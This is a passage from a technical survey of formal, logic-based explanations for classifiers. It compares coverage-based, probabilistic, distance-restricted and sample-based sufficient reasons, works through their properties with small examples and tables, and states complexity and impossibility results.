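For the decision on (1, 1, 0), the sets {(A, 1)}, {(B, 1)} and {(A, 1), (B, 1)} each cover only the last two instances in the table. No sufficient reason covers more, so all three are plain coverage-based explanations. But the third is reducible, because removing (B, 1) leaves {(A, 1)}, which still guarantees class 1. The minimal form excludes the third set, and the preferred form keeps only one of the first two.

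A literal can remain in this way only if the rest of the explanation implies it. The set {(A, 1), (C, 0)} is also sufficient, but it covers only (1, 1, 0), so even the plain form excludes it.

Minimal coverage-based explanations are irreducible. Suppose E is one, but E \ {l} is still sufficient for some literal l in E. Since E \ {l} has fewer literals, it covers at least as much as E, and it cannot cover more because E is coverage-based. The two coverages are therefore equal, so E \ {l} is a smaller plain explanation inside E, which contradicts the minimality of E. Preferred explanations are also irreducible, because they are minimal.

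### 252 irreducible explanations and one useful one

Cooper and Amgoud also give an example in which one feature records whether at least a given number of the others equal 1. With 11 features, the example could describe a student's results in a course. Features f₁ to f₁₀ record whether the student passed each of ten assignments, and f₁₁ records whether the student passed the course, which requires passing at least five assignments. The classifier issues a certificate exactly when f₁₁ = 1.

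A student who passed everything asks why they received a certificate. The natural answer, {(f₁₁, 1)}, is a minimal sufficient reason. So is any set of five passed assignments. Five guarantee that the student passed the course, but any four of them are not sufficient, because a student who passed only those four would receive no certificate. There are C(10, 5) = 252 such sets. Cooper and Amgoud's formula would give 462, because it counts choices from all eleven features instead of from the ten other than f₁₁.

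An explainer that returns all 253 minimal sufficient reasons satisfies success, non-triviality and irreducibility, but few students would read a list that long. With twenty assignments and a threshold of ten, the list would have 184,757 entries.

Only one explanation on the list is coverage-based. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible instances, because the ten assignments determine f₁₁. The explanation {(f₁₁, 1)} covers the 638 instances with at least five passed assignments. A set of five passed assignments covers only 32 of those 638, so no such set is coverage-based.

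This reduction requires a feature that summarises the others. If the clerk deletes f₁₁ and the classifier counts the assignments itself, no constraint remains, and all 252 explanations are coverage-based again.

Coverage also cannot show which features a classifier uses. One program might check f₁₁, while another might count the assignments instead. Both give the same class to every possible instance, so they receive the same coverage-based explanation, {(f₁₁, 1)}, although the second never uses f₁₁. Similarly, when A = B, the preferred form may cite B for a classifier that uses only A. Gorji and Rubin accept this consequence because they require explanations to depend only on the classes that the classifier gives to possible instances. Cooper and Amgoud present coverage as a way to detect accidental correlations between features and decisions, but it detects them only when the accidental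 explanation covers less than another one.

### Independence and non-equivalence

Cooper and Amgoud introduce two properties that exclude lists like the one with 253 entries:

- **Independence** means that no explanation of a decision covers strictly less than another explanation of the same decision.
- **Non-equivalence** means that no two different explanations of the same decision have the same coverage.

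The course list violates independence, because {(f₁₁, 1)} covers more than each of the others. If an explainer returns both {(A, 1)} and {(B, 1)} when A = B, it satisfies independence but violates non-equivalence. A third new property, consistency, requires explanations to satisfy the constraints. Every explainer in the paper satisfies it, because any part of a possible instance satisfies the constraints.

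All three kinds of coverage-based explanation satisfy independence by definition, because a sufficient reason that covers strictly less than another is not coverage-based. Only the preferred form is guaranteed to satisfy non-equivalence.

The table gives Cooper and Amgoud's results for the six types computed from the whole feature space. They also study five types computed from a sample.

| Type of explanation | Success | Non-triviality | Irreducibility | Coherence | Consistency | Independence | Non-equivalence |
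|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sufficient reasons, ignoring constraints | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| minimal sufficient reasons, ignoring constraints | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| minimal sufficient reasons, with constraints | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| coverage-based, plain | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| coverage-based, minimal | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
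| coverage-based, preferred | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

All eleven types in the paper satisfy success and non-triviality, so these two properties cannot help anyone choose between the types. Coherence and consistency do not separate these six either. All the differences in the table come from irreducibility, independence and non-equivalence.

The second row mixes results with and without constraints. Its "yes" for irreducibility is correct only without constraints, because the OR classifier's explanation {(f₁, 0), (f₂, 0)} is reducible when (1, 0) is impossible. The "yes" for non-equivalence in the first two rows also assumes no constraints. If f₁ = f₂, the OR classifier's explanations {(f₁, 1)} and {(f₂, 1)} both cover only (1, 1). But the "no" for independence in the second row is correct only with constraints, because without them nested coverage would require one minimal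 reason to contain another. If all three properties are judged under constraints, minimal sufficient reasons that ignore the constraints fail all of them.

Cooper and Amgoud write that the preferred explainer is "the only one that satisfies all the properties". This is true of the eleven types they compare, but not of explainers in general. An explainer that returns just one minimal sufficient reason for each decision, computed with the constraints, also satisfies all seven properties. Independence and non-equivalence only restrict how explanations in the same list relate to each other, so a list with one entry cannot violate them. In the course example, this explainer could return the first five assignments and leave out the fact that the student passed the course.

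### Short explanations or general ones

Two years earlier, Gorji and Rubin had considered requiring explanations to have the largest possible coverage, but decided against it because this can eliminate shorter explanations. In a case study that shows this conflict, they trained a decision tree on data from 6,945 patients with head injuries to predict whether the outcome would be favourable, then explained one favourable prediction.

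Without constraints, the prediction had one minimal sufficient reason, with four literals: the patient was not in the sixth age group, was not in the seventh, and had particular results for motor response and pupils. Gorji and Rubin then added the constraint that each patient belongs to exactly one category of each kind. The number of minimal sufficient reasons rose to eight, but these had only two different coverages. The original reason represented one coverage. A reason with three literals represented the other, replacing the two statements about age with one, that the patient was in the first age group.

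The shorter reason excludes the second to fifth age groups and so covers fewer patients, which means a coverage-based explainer would drop it and keep the longer one. Gorji and Rubin keep both, because they see no reason to prefer one without further assumptions about what the user wants. A doctor can learn more from the longer reason about how the tree classifies other patients, but the shorter one is easier to read and just as correct for this patient.

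Removing equivalent explanations does not always reduce their number. Gorji and Rubin also explained why a decision tree classified a noughts-and-crosses board as a win for X. The decision had 8 minimal sufficient reasons without constraints, 11 when no square could hold both symbols, and 46 when the players also had to take turns with X moving first. No two of the 46 were equivalent. One of them consisted only of three particular blank squares and a corner held by O, and included no square held by X.

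### The price of coverage

To test whether E is coverage-based, a program must check that E is sufficient and that every set E′ ⊆ x with strictly larger coverage fits some possible instance of another class. The second condition has the form "for every E′, there is an instance y".

Cooper and Amgoud prove that testing coverage is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks problems by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate in their definitions. Testing sufficiency belongs to the first level. Unless the hierarchy collapses, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time program can test coverage, even if each call to a SAT solver counts as a single step.

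The proof translates any statement of the form "for every w there is a z such that φ(w, z)", where w and z are strings of n bits, into a classifier with 4n + 1 features. Each w becomes a rival explanation with larger coverage, and a z becomes a counterexample to that rival. The explanation being tested is coverage-based exactly when every rival has a counterexample, that is, when the original statement is true.

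Cooper and Amgoud's algorithm for finding a coverage-based explanation starts with the whole instance and repeatedly replaces the current explanation with a sufficient reason of larger coverage. With n features, it needs at most n rounds, because the current explanation initially implies n of the instance's literals and each replacement reduces that number. The algorithm then deletes removable literals to obtain a minimal explanation. Enumerating all the preferred explanations of a decision is even harder, and Cooper and Amgoud leave it as an open problem.

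The test is easier when the constraints only connect conditions on the same feature, such as "an income above 30 is also above 20". An explanation then gives a range of allowed values for each feature. If a sufficient reason with a wider range exists, widening one of the explanation's ranges by a single step also gives a sufficient reason. A program therefore only has to test these single steps, which takes polynomially many calls to a SAT solver.

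### Constraints in software and data

Conditions of this kind are common in models built from decision trees. PyXAI is a Python library that computes formal explanations. *Coverage Reasons*, part of its documentation, describes a small random forest that approves applicants who earn more than 20,000 dollars or have a permanent position. An applicant with a permanent position and an income of 33,000 has three minimal sufficient reasons: income above 20,000, income above 30,000 and the permanent position. The second covers fewer cases than the first, so only the first and third are coverage-based.

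PyXAI also explained a decision by a forest of 100 trees trained on Australian credit data. The plain coverage-based explanation had 473 literals, which PyXAI condensed into nine statements about features. Most of the literals were redundant because a value of at most 5, for example, is also below every higher threshold in the forest. The plain form's failure of irreducibility is therefore a problem in practice as well as in theory. For a single decision tree trained on the same data, PyXAI condensed the plain and minimal explanations to the same six conditions.

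For decision trees, constraints can make even ordinary explanations harder to compute. According to *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (2024), finding one minimal sufficient reason takes polynomial time without constraints but is NP-hard under arbitrary ones. The problem becomes polynomial again if a program can quickly work out what the constraints imply, as it can for thresholds on numerical features.

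Someone also has to supply the constraints. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) extracts them from a dataset with existing rule-learning methods and uses them to shorten explanations. Its method also reports which rules each explanation relies on so that people can check them, because a false rule can make an explanation wrong. In an example from Gorji and Rubin, doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, so "drug A and not drug B" shortens to "drug A". If a doctor later prescribes both, the shorter explanation fits the new patient but may no longer guarantee the class.

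Constraints remain an optional addition to the theory. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) cites the work on constraints as an extension but defines a new type of explanation over the complete feature space, so an impossible instance can still count against an explanation of this type.

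## Probabilistic and local explanations: when a weaker guarantee changes the properties

Sufficient reasons are often long because they must guarantee the class of every instance they fit. Researchers have shortened them by weakening this guarantee in two ways. A probabilistic explanation needs to be right only for a large enough share of the instances it fits, and a distance-restricted explanation only for those close to the instance explained. The empty set can become an explanation under either change, even though the classifier assigns two classes. A probabilistic explanation can also be irreducible without being minimal.

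### Explanations that hold for a share δ of instances

Wäldchen and colleagues introduced probabilistic explanations in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019), where they called them δ-relevant sets. The original definition covers two-valued features, and Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, extended it to features with more values. The precision of a set E ⊆ x is the share of the instances containing E that have the same class as x:

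prec(E) = |{y : E ⊆ y and κ(y) = κ(x)}| / |{y : E ⊆ y}|.

The set E is δ-sufficient when prec(E) ≥ δ. With δ = 1, it is an ordinary sufficient reason. Izza and colleagues distinguish three senses in which a δ-sufficient set can be small:

- It is minimal if no proper subset is δ-sufficient.
- It is locally minimal if removing any one literal leaves a set that is not δ-sufficient.
- It has minimum size if no δ-sufficient part of x has fewer literals.

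A probabilistic guarantee can make an explanation much shorter. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a classifier with 1,000 binary features. The first has a weight of 1,000 and each of the others has a weight of 1. The classifier assigns class 1 if the weights of the features that equal 1 add up to at least 1,250. When every feature equals 1, a sufficient reason needs the first feature and 250 of the others. But the first feature alone has a precision of at least 0.999999, because about 500 of the other 999 features equal 1 when their values are random, and only 250 are needed.

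These definitions count every instance in the feature space equally. Subercaseaux and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who receives a 0.95-sufficient reason for a refusal, which they take to mean that the bank would reject 95% of applicants with the same profile. That interpretation is correct only if real applicants are spread evenly over the feature space. If most people with this profile resemble each other in their remaining features, the true share could be far from 95%.

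### Nine instances and an empty explanation

Suppose two features, f₁ and f₂, each take the values 0, 1 and 2. A classifier assigns class 1 when both features equal 1 or neither does, and class 0 otherwise. Five of the nine instances therefore have class 1: (1, 1), (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2). The table shows the four candidate explanations of the decision on (1, 1), with δ = 0.5.

| Set | Instances it fits | Of class 1 | Precision | δ-sufficient |
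|---|---|---|---|---|
| {(f₁, 1), (f₂, 1)} | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| {(f₁, 1)} | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | no |
| {(f₂, 1)} | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | no |
| ∅ | 9 | 5 | 5/9 | yes |

The full pair is locally minimal, because removing either literal lowers the precision to 1/3. But it is not minimal, because the empty set also passes and is therefore the only minimal explanation.

For ordinary sufficient reasons, irreducible and minimal mean the same thing, because a sufficient reason stays sufficient when we add literals to it. Precision, however, can fall when we add a literal. Here it is 5/9 for the empty set, 1/3 for either literal alone, and 1 for the pair. The deletion procedure tries removing one literal at a time, so it stops at the pair whichever literal it tries first. With ordinary sufficient reasons, every minimal reason can be reached by some order of deletion, but here no order reaches the empty set, which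 is the only minimal reason.

A small change in δ can also have a large effect. At δ = 0.55, the only minimal explanation of this decision contains no features, but at δ = 0.56 it is the entire instance.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues had already published an example of the same kind in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), with three two-valued features, the instance (1, 1, 1) and δ = 5/8. The whole instance and the empty set both pass, but removing any single feature from the instance leaves a set that fails. Only one classifier fits these facts, and it assigns class 0 when exactly two of the three features equal 1 and class 1 otherwise. Removing one feature leaves a set that fits the original instance and one other, so the set fails only if the other instance has class 0. The three possible removals therefore give three instances of class 0, and the remaining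 five must all have class 1 for the empty set to reach 5/8.

Two binary features are too few for such an example. A single literal would fit two instances, so it could fail only if its precision were 1/2 and δ were above 1/2. If both literals failed, at least two of the four instances would have the other class, so the empty set would fail too.

### The three properties under a threshold

None of these papers checks whether probabilistic explanations satisfy success, non-triviality and irreducibility. The results in the next table are new, but they follow quickly from the definitions. They assume a fixed δ below 1 and classifiers that assign at least two classes.

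| What the explainer returns | Success | Non-triviality | Irreducibility | Always minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every δ-sufficient set | yes | no | no | no |
| the locally minimal ones | yes | no | yes | no |
| the minimal ones | yes | no | yes | yes |

Success holds because the whole instance has precision 1 and has finitely many subsets.

Non-triviality fails because the precision of the empty set is the share of the feature space that belongs to the class. When this share is at least δ, every decision in that class has the empty set as its only minimal explanation. The college denies 9 of its 16 possible applicants, so at δ = 0.5 an explainer that returns minimal explanations would give every rejected applicant an empty one. Every two-class classifier has this problem when δ is 0.5 or lower, because at least one class covers at least half of the feature space. A higher threshold helps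 only with some classifiers. A classifier that computes the logical OR of n two-valued features assigns class 1 to all but one of the 2ⁿ instances, and this share exceeds any δ below 1 once n is large enough.

Izza and colleagues do not exclude the empty set as an explanation. In one of their examples, the empty set has a precision of 21/32, and they reject it only because that is below δ, which is 0.93. Subercaseaux and colleagues also allow the smallest explanation to have size 0.

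Irreducibility holds but now excludes very little, because an explanation is irreducible whenever it does not guarantee the class. Consider the applicant with E = 1, F = 0, W = 1 and GPA = 0, whom the college admits. The set {(E, 1)} has a precision of 7/8, and {(E, 1), (GPA, 0)} has a precision of 3/4. Adding the poor average lowers the precision, but the longer set is still irreducible. To exclude it, we would have to require that removing any literal lowers the precision below δ, which is the same as requiring local minimality.

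Probabilistic explanations also lose validity and coherence. At δ = 0.85, the only minimal explanation of this applicant's admission is {(E, 1)}. It also fits the applicant (1, 1, 0, 0), whom the college denies and whose explanation is {(F, 1), (W, 0), (GPA, 0)}, so two explanations of different classes fit the same person. Izza and colleagues criticise popular tools for this fault, writing that an explanation consistent with both an approved and a declined loan "offers no insight" into the refusal. Every probabilistic explanation with a precision below 1 has the same fault, though the user at least knows the largest possible share of exceptions.

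### When single removals are still enough

For some classifiers, every locally minimal explanation is also minimal. Suppose all features have two values and the classifier is monotonic, as the college's is. Each feature then has a favourable value and an unfavourable one for a given class. Removing an unfavourable literal never lowers the precision, so a locally minimal explanation contains only favourable literals. Removing a favourable literal never raises the precision, so if no literal can be removed from such an explanation on its own, no larger set of literals can be removed either.

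This argument fits a result of Arenas and colleagues, who prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can find a minimal δ-sufficient reason for monotonic decision trees, but that none can do so for decision trees in general unless P = NP. When δ = 1, however, the deletion procedure solves the problem quickly for any decision tree.

For a decision tree, searching for a smaller set of literals is harder than computing the precision. To compute the precision, Izza and colleagues count the instances that reach each leaf by multiplying the numbers of values still allowed along the path, then add up the results. Arenas and colleagues first show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a set of literals has a smaller subset whose precision is at least as high. When precision can fall and rise again, a program cannot rule out small subsets by testing large ones.

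For classifiers given as Boolean circuits, computing the precision is hard too. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) cites a proof by Wäldchen and colleagues that deciding whether a δ-sufficient set with at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete. Roughly, a program would have to guess a set and then solve a hard counting problem to check it.

The gap seems to be rare in decision trees. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) report that 99.8% of the locally minimal explanations for decision trees in earlier experiments were also minimal. They therefore compute locally minimal explanations for random forests and for neural networks with two-valued weights, using sampling or approximate counting to estimate the precision. On the neural networks, their explanations were between one third and two thirds shorter than ordinary minimal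 sufficient reasons. The 99.8% figure comes from particular trees, so it does not show that the gap is equally rare in other classifiers.

Subercaseaux and colleagues found a fast method for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of two-valued features with a threshold. Their program starts from the empty set and adds features in order of how strongly they support the decision, strongest first, until the estimated precision is high enough. Computing the exact size of the smallest explanation is intractable under standard assumptions, so the program picks a random precision threshold between δ − ε and δ + ε, for a small tolerance ε. With probability at least 1 − γ, it returns a smallest explanation for that threshold, in time roughly proportional to d/(ε²γ²) for d features. According to Subercaseaux and colleagues, linear models are the first class of models with such a result.

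### Averaging over all instances

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, show that precision becomes monotonic when averaged over all instances. Their global explanation is a set of features, rather than literals, for which the precision of the corresponding literals, averaged over every instance x, is at least δ. Adding a feature never lowers this average, so a program that removes one feature at a time always ends with a minimal set.

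The nine-instance classifier shows the difference. With no features, the average precision is the chance that two random instances have the same class, (5/9)² + (4/9)² = 41/81 (about 0.51). With either feature alone, the average is 5/9 (about 0.56), and with both it is 1. The precision for (1, 1) still falls when we add the first literal, but gains on other instances outweigh this loss.

For any classifier that runs in polynomial time, Bassan and colleagues prove that a program can find a minimal global explanation in polynomial time if it measures precision on a fixed dataset. For single decisions by neural networks or tree ensembles, the same problem has no polynomial-time solution unless P = NP. With n features, some classifiers have on the order of 2ⁿ/√n minimal global explanations when δ is below 1, although there is only one when δ = 1.

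Averaging does not restore non-triviality. If a two-class classifier assigns a share p of the instances to one class, the empty set has an average precision of p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.5, the empty set is therefore the only minimal global explanation of every two-class classifier.

### Explanations that hold nearby

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, instead weaken sufficiency by considering only instances close to x. They choose a distance ε and a way of measuring it, such as the number of features that change or the sum of the changes. A set E ⊆ x is sufficient within distance ε when every instance y that contains E and lies within ε of x has the same class as x. An instance within ε of x that has a different class is an adversarial example. If there is none, the classifier is ε-robust at x.

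The guarantee is weaker but has no exceptions within its range, so monotonicity still holds, as Huang and Marques-Silva prove. A locally minimal explanation is therefore always minimal, and the deletion procedure works as before if it calls a program that searches for adversarial examples. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) concludes that computing these explanations is as hard as deciding robustness, apart from a factor for the number of features. Huang and Marques-Silva tested the method on 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had five features and 300 units, far more than the few dozen units that exact methods could handle.

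The empty set fits every instance within distance ε of x, so it is sufficient within that distance exactly when the classifier is ε-robust at x. It is then also the only minimal explanation. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) state this as a special case in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*. One of the algorithms in the 2023 paper first searches for an adversarial example and returns the empty set if it finds none.

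Both papers use an example with three numerical features, where the class is 1 when 0 < f₁ < 2 and 4f₁ ≥ f₂ + f₃. They explain the decision on (1, 1, 1) and measure distance by the sum of the changes. They give explanations for a distance limit of ε = 1 and for no limit. Working through the other distances gives three cases.

| Distance ε | The only minimal explanation |
|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | ∅ |
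| above 0.5 and up to 2 | {(f₁, 1)} |
| above 2 | {(f₁, 1), (f₂, 1), (f₃, 1)} |

The first change comes at 0.5 because lowering f₁ to just below 0.5 makes 4f₁ less than 2, the sum of the other two features. The second comes at 2 because raising f₂ or f₃ by more than 2 brings their sum above 4.

A set that is sufficient within a large distance is also sufficient within a smaller one, so each minimal explanation for the larger distance contains one for the smaller. The number of minimal explanations can fall as the distance ε grows, although Huang and Marques-Silva write that it never does. One of their examples shows this. Two features range from 0 to 1, the instance (1, 1) has class 1, and (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (1, 0) have class 0. Suppose every other instance has class 1, and measure distance by the largest change in any one feature. At ε = 0.5, the class changes only if both features change,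 so {(f₁, 1)} and {(f₂, 1)} are both minimal explanations. At ε = 1, changing either feature alone can change the class, so the only minimal explanation is the whole instance.

### What an empty local explanation tells the user

Suppose the college counts how many features differ and sets ε = 1. Only one of its 16 possible applicants then receives an empty explanation, the one with E = 0, F = 1, W = 0 and GPA = 0. No single change would get this applicant admitted. If someone tells them what the empty explanation means, they can learn from it that passing the exam would not be enough, which the ordinary explanation {(E, 0)} does not show.

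An empty probabilistic explanation carries no such assurance. On the nine-instance classifier, changing either feature of (1, 1) to any other value changes the class, yet the only minimal probabilistic explanation at δ = 0.5 is empty. The distance-restricted explanation, with ε = 1 and the same way of counting changes, contains both features.

An empty distance-restricted explanation certifies robustness only if the search program has proved that no adversarial example exists. A search that merely fails to find one could produce a false certificate, so Huang and Marques-Silva require the program to be complete, meaning that it reports an adversarial example whenever there is one. A non-empty explanation does not prove that the classifier lacks robustness, since the program may have kept features only because it ran out of time.

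The certificate also depends on the chosen distance ε. If ε is tiny, almost every decision is robust and almost every explanation is empty. When the contrastive algorithm of Izza and Marques-Silva finds no adversarial example, it reports that ε is too small and stops. The same result can thus be read as evidence that the classifier is robust or as a sign that the user should choose a larger ε. Training methods that make networks more robust would produce more of these empty explanations. Boumazouza and colleagues note that such training reduces networks' sensitivity to small changes but does not eliminate it.

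### Whether to keep non-triviality

Enforcing non-triviality would harm distance-restricted explanations. When every instance within ε has the same class, an explainer that can't return the empty set must either give no explanation or name features that make no difference within that distance. On an image, it might highlight an irrelevant pixel.

One could restrict the property to instances that have an adversarial example within ε. Every correct explainer would then satisfy it, so it could not distinguish between them, though it could still expose a faulty program. A more useful version would require the explainer, whenever its explanation is empty, to report that no change within ε alters the class, and to give ε and the distance measure.

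The case for keeping non-triviality is stronger for probabilistic explanations, because an explanation can be empty just because the class is common. The simplest way to rule out empty explanations is to set δ above the share of the largest class. In the nine-instance example, any δ above 5/9 is enough. But if one class covers 99.99% of the feature space, δ has to exceed 0.9999, and the explanations may be almost as long as ordinary sufficient reasons.

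Another remedy is to require an explanation's precision to be at least δ and higher than that of the empty set. As long as the classifier assigns two classes, the whole instance meets both conditions, so success holds. Non-triviality holds because the empty set fails the second condition. If the explainer returns only sets that break one of the conditions when any single literal is removed, irreducibility also holds, because each removal leaves a set with a precision below 1. All three properties are then compatible with a threshold below 1, and the deletion procedure can find such an explanation. For (1, 1) in the nine-instance example, the explanation is the full pair.

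A literal that hardly matters can easily meet this second condition. If a bank's classifier refuses 99% of all possible applicants, a literal that raises the share to 99.1% would meet it. A customer would learn more from an empty explanation together with the 99% figure.

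## Explanations computed from a sample of instances: success, irreducibility and coherence conflict

When an explainer can search the whole feature space, minimal sufficient reasons satisfy success, irreducibility and coherence together. Often, though, the explainer has only a limited sample of instances with known classes. It can then satisfy any two of the three properties, but it cannot guarantee all three if each explanation must also be part of the instance it explains.

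### Why programs use samples

A company may keep its classifier secret, or the classifier may be a neural network too large to translate into logic. In either case, a program can only submit instances to the classifier and record the classes it returns. To prove that a set of literals guarantees a class, the program would have to submit every instance that satisfies those literals. Cooper and Amgoud propose checking the set against a sample instead. According to *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), the sample can be the classifier's training data, or it can come from the sampling methods of tools such as LIME, SHAP and Anchors.

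Let D be a sample that contains x. A sample-based sufficient reason for κ(x) is defined like an ordinary one, except that it only has to guarantee the class for the instances in D. Every sample below includes instances of at least two classes, because one-class samples lead to empty explanations, which are a separate problem.

Suppose the sample has m instances and n features. To test E, a program compares at most n literals with each instance, which takes time of order mn. The deletion procedure runs this test once per literal, so it finds a minimal sample-based reason in time of order mn². For 1,000 instances with 50 two-valued features, that is at most 2.5 million value comparisons, while the feature space has more than 10¹⁵ instances. The running time does not depend on how complicated the classifier is. *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts sample-based explanations because its method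 has to test sets of features in negligible time.

Using a sample also makes coverage-based explanations tractable. Cooper and Amgoud's algorithm finds one in time of order m²n², whereas even checking whether a candidate is such an explanation over the whole feature space is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

Finding the shortest sample-based reason is still NP-hard. In *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva (2026) give a sample of nine instances with five features, A to E. One instance has the value 1 for every feature. One existing program explains that instance's class with A, C and D, and another with A, B, C and E. Both explanations are irreducible, but the second is longer. Their program, CovAXp, uses a heuristic to look for short explanations. On 35 datasets, its explanations had 2.48 literals on average, compared with 2.36 for the shortest possible,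 and CovAXp took less than a second.

### One new instance can overturn an explanation

Sample-based explanations tend to be short because a sample contains fewer counterexamples than the feature space. For example, Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier that assigns class 1 when f₁ = f₂ = 1 or f₃ = f₄ = 1. In their six-instance sample, {(f₁, 1)} alone is a sufficient reason for class 1, because no instance has f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0. Cooper and Amgoud list brevity as an advantage of samples, but this explanation is short because it omits f₂ = 1, which the classifier requires alongside f₁ = 1 unless f₃ = f₄ = 1.

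Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier (2023), in *Argument-based Explanation Functions*, prove that every minimal sufficient reason for an instance in the sample contains a minimal sample-based one. They also use an example from Amgoud's 2021 talk, in which a classifier predicts whether a person will go hiking.

| Case | Vacation | Concert | Meeting | Exhibition | Hiking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
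| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In case 5, the person does not go hiking, and this decision has three minimal sample-based reasons: {(vacation, 0)}, {(meeting, 1)} and {(concert, 1), (exhibition, 0)}. The third reason is irreducible because the person goes hiking in case 7, which has a concert, and in case 2, which has no exhibition.

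Suppose someone adds an eighth case, in which the person is on vacation, has a concert but no meeting or exhibition, and goes hiking. The pair fits this case too, so it no longer counts as a sufficient reason for staying at home. Case 5 and the classifier have not changed, so the explanation was wrong from the start, but the first seven cases included no counterexample.

The sample also produces incoherent explanations. One reason for not hiking in case 1 is {(vacation, 0)}, and one reason for hiking in case 2 is {(meeting, 0)}. Both apply to a person who is not on vacation and has no meeting, but they give opposite decisions, so at least one is false. In the seven cases, the person has a meeting exactly when they are not on vacation, so we cannot tell from the sample which reason is false.

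For this sample, an explainer can avoid the conflict by citing only the vacation feature. It would explain hiking by {(vacation, 1)} and staying at home by {(vacation, 0)}, which satisfies success, irreducibility and coherence. Citing only the meeting feature would also work. For some samples, however, no choice of features avoids the conflict.

### Irreducible in the sample or in the feature space

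Irreducibility requires a counterexample for each literal l in an explanation E of κ(x). Amgoud and colleagues define two forms, one in which the counterexample must come from the sample and one in which it may come from anywhere in the feature space.

- **Irreducible in the sample:** some instance y in D has κ(y) ≠ κ(x) and E \ {l} ⊆ y.
- **Irreducible in the feature space:** some possible instance y, in D or not, has κ(y) ≠ κ(x) and E \ {l} ⊆ y.

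An explanation that is irreducible in the sample D is also irreducible in the feature space, because any counterexample in D is also in the feature space. Amgoud and colleagues call the feature-space form "strong irreducibility", which is confusing because it is the weaker condition.

The converse fails. Suppose a classifier assigns class 1 when exactly one of two binary features equals 1, and the sample contains only (0, 0) and (0, 1).

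| Instance (f₁, f₂) | Class | In the sample |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | yes |
| (0, 1) | 1 | yes |
| (1, 0) | 1 | no |
| (1, 1) | 0 | no |

The whole instance is the only real sufficient reason for the class of (0, 0), so it is irreducible in the feature space. But removing (f₁, 0) leaves {(f₂, 0)}, whose only counterexample, (1, 0), is not in the sample, so the whole instance is reducible in the sample.

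An explainer that is irreducible in the sample must therefore drop (f₁, 0) and return the false explanation {(f₂, 0)}. If (1, 0) joins the sample, the explainer must replace {(f₂, 0)} with the whole instance. Amgoud and colleagues use this change to prove two further conflicts. When the sample grows, an explainer that satisfies feasibility, validity, success and irreducibility in the sample cannot guarantee that old explanations survive, nor can it guarantee that no new ones appear.

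### The impossibility theorem

Amgoud and colleagues prove that no explainer satisfies feasibility, success, coherence and irreducibility in the sample. Their proof uses a sample of three instances with two binary features:

| Instance (f₁, f₂) | Class |
|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 2 |

Suppose an explainer has all four properties. Success, feasibility and coherence together imply validity, so its explanations cannot fit a sampled instance of another class. Feasibility requires an explanation of the decision on (0, 1) to be one of that instance's four subsets.

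| Candidate for (0, 1) | Sampled instances of other classes that it fits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | not valid |
| {(f₁, 0)} | (0, 0) | not valid |
| {(f₂, 1)} | none | valid and irreducible |
| {(f₁, 0), (f₂, 1)} | none | reducible |

The rest of the proof takes three steps:

1. Only {(f₂, 1)} remains for (0, 1), and by success the explainer must return it.
2. The decision on (1, 0) is the same with the two features exchanged, so the explainer must return {(f₁, 1)}.
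3. Both explanations fit (1, 1), but they explain different classes. This contradicts coherence.

The instance (1, 1) is not in the sample. If the classifier assigns it class 0, the explanation {(f₁, 1)} is false. If it assigns class 1, the explanation {(f₂, 1)} is false. If it assigns class 2, both explanations are false.

The published example has three classes, but two are enough. In the following new example with three binary features, each decision has only one minimal sample-based reason.

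| Instance (f₁, f₂, f₃) | Class | Only minimal reason |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | {(f₁, 1)} |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | {(f₂, 0), (f₃, 1)} |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | {(f₁, 0), (f₃, 0)} |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | {(f₂, 1)} |

The explainer must return {(f₁, 1)} for class 0 and {(f₂, 1)} for class 1, and both explanations fit (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The conflict can therefore also arise when a bank only accepts or refuses.

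The theorem depends on the form of irreducibility used. An explainer that returns the minimal sufficient reasons from the whole feature space satisfies success, coherence and irreducibility in the feature space. If the classifier assigns class 0 to (1, 1) in the three-instance example, this explainer gives {(f₂, 1)} for (0, 1) and the whole instance for (1, 0). It keeps (f₂, 0) in the second explanation because removing it would leave a set that also matches (1, 1). A program with access only to the sample cannot determine this.

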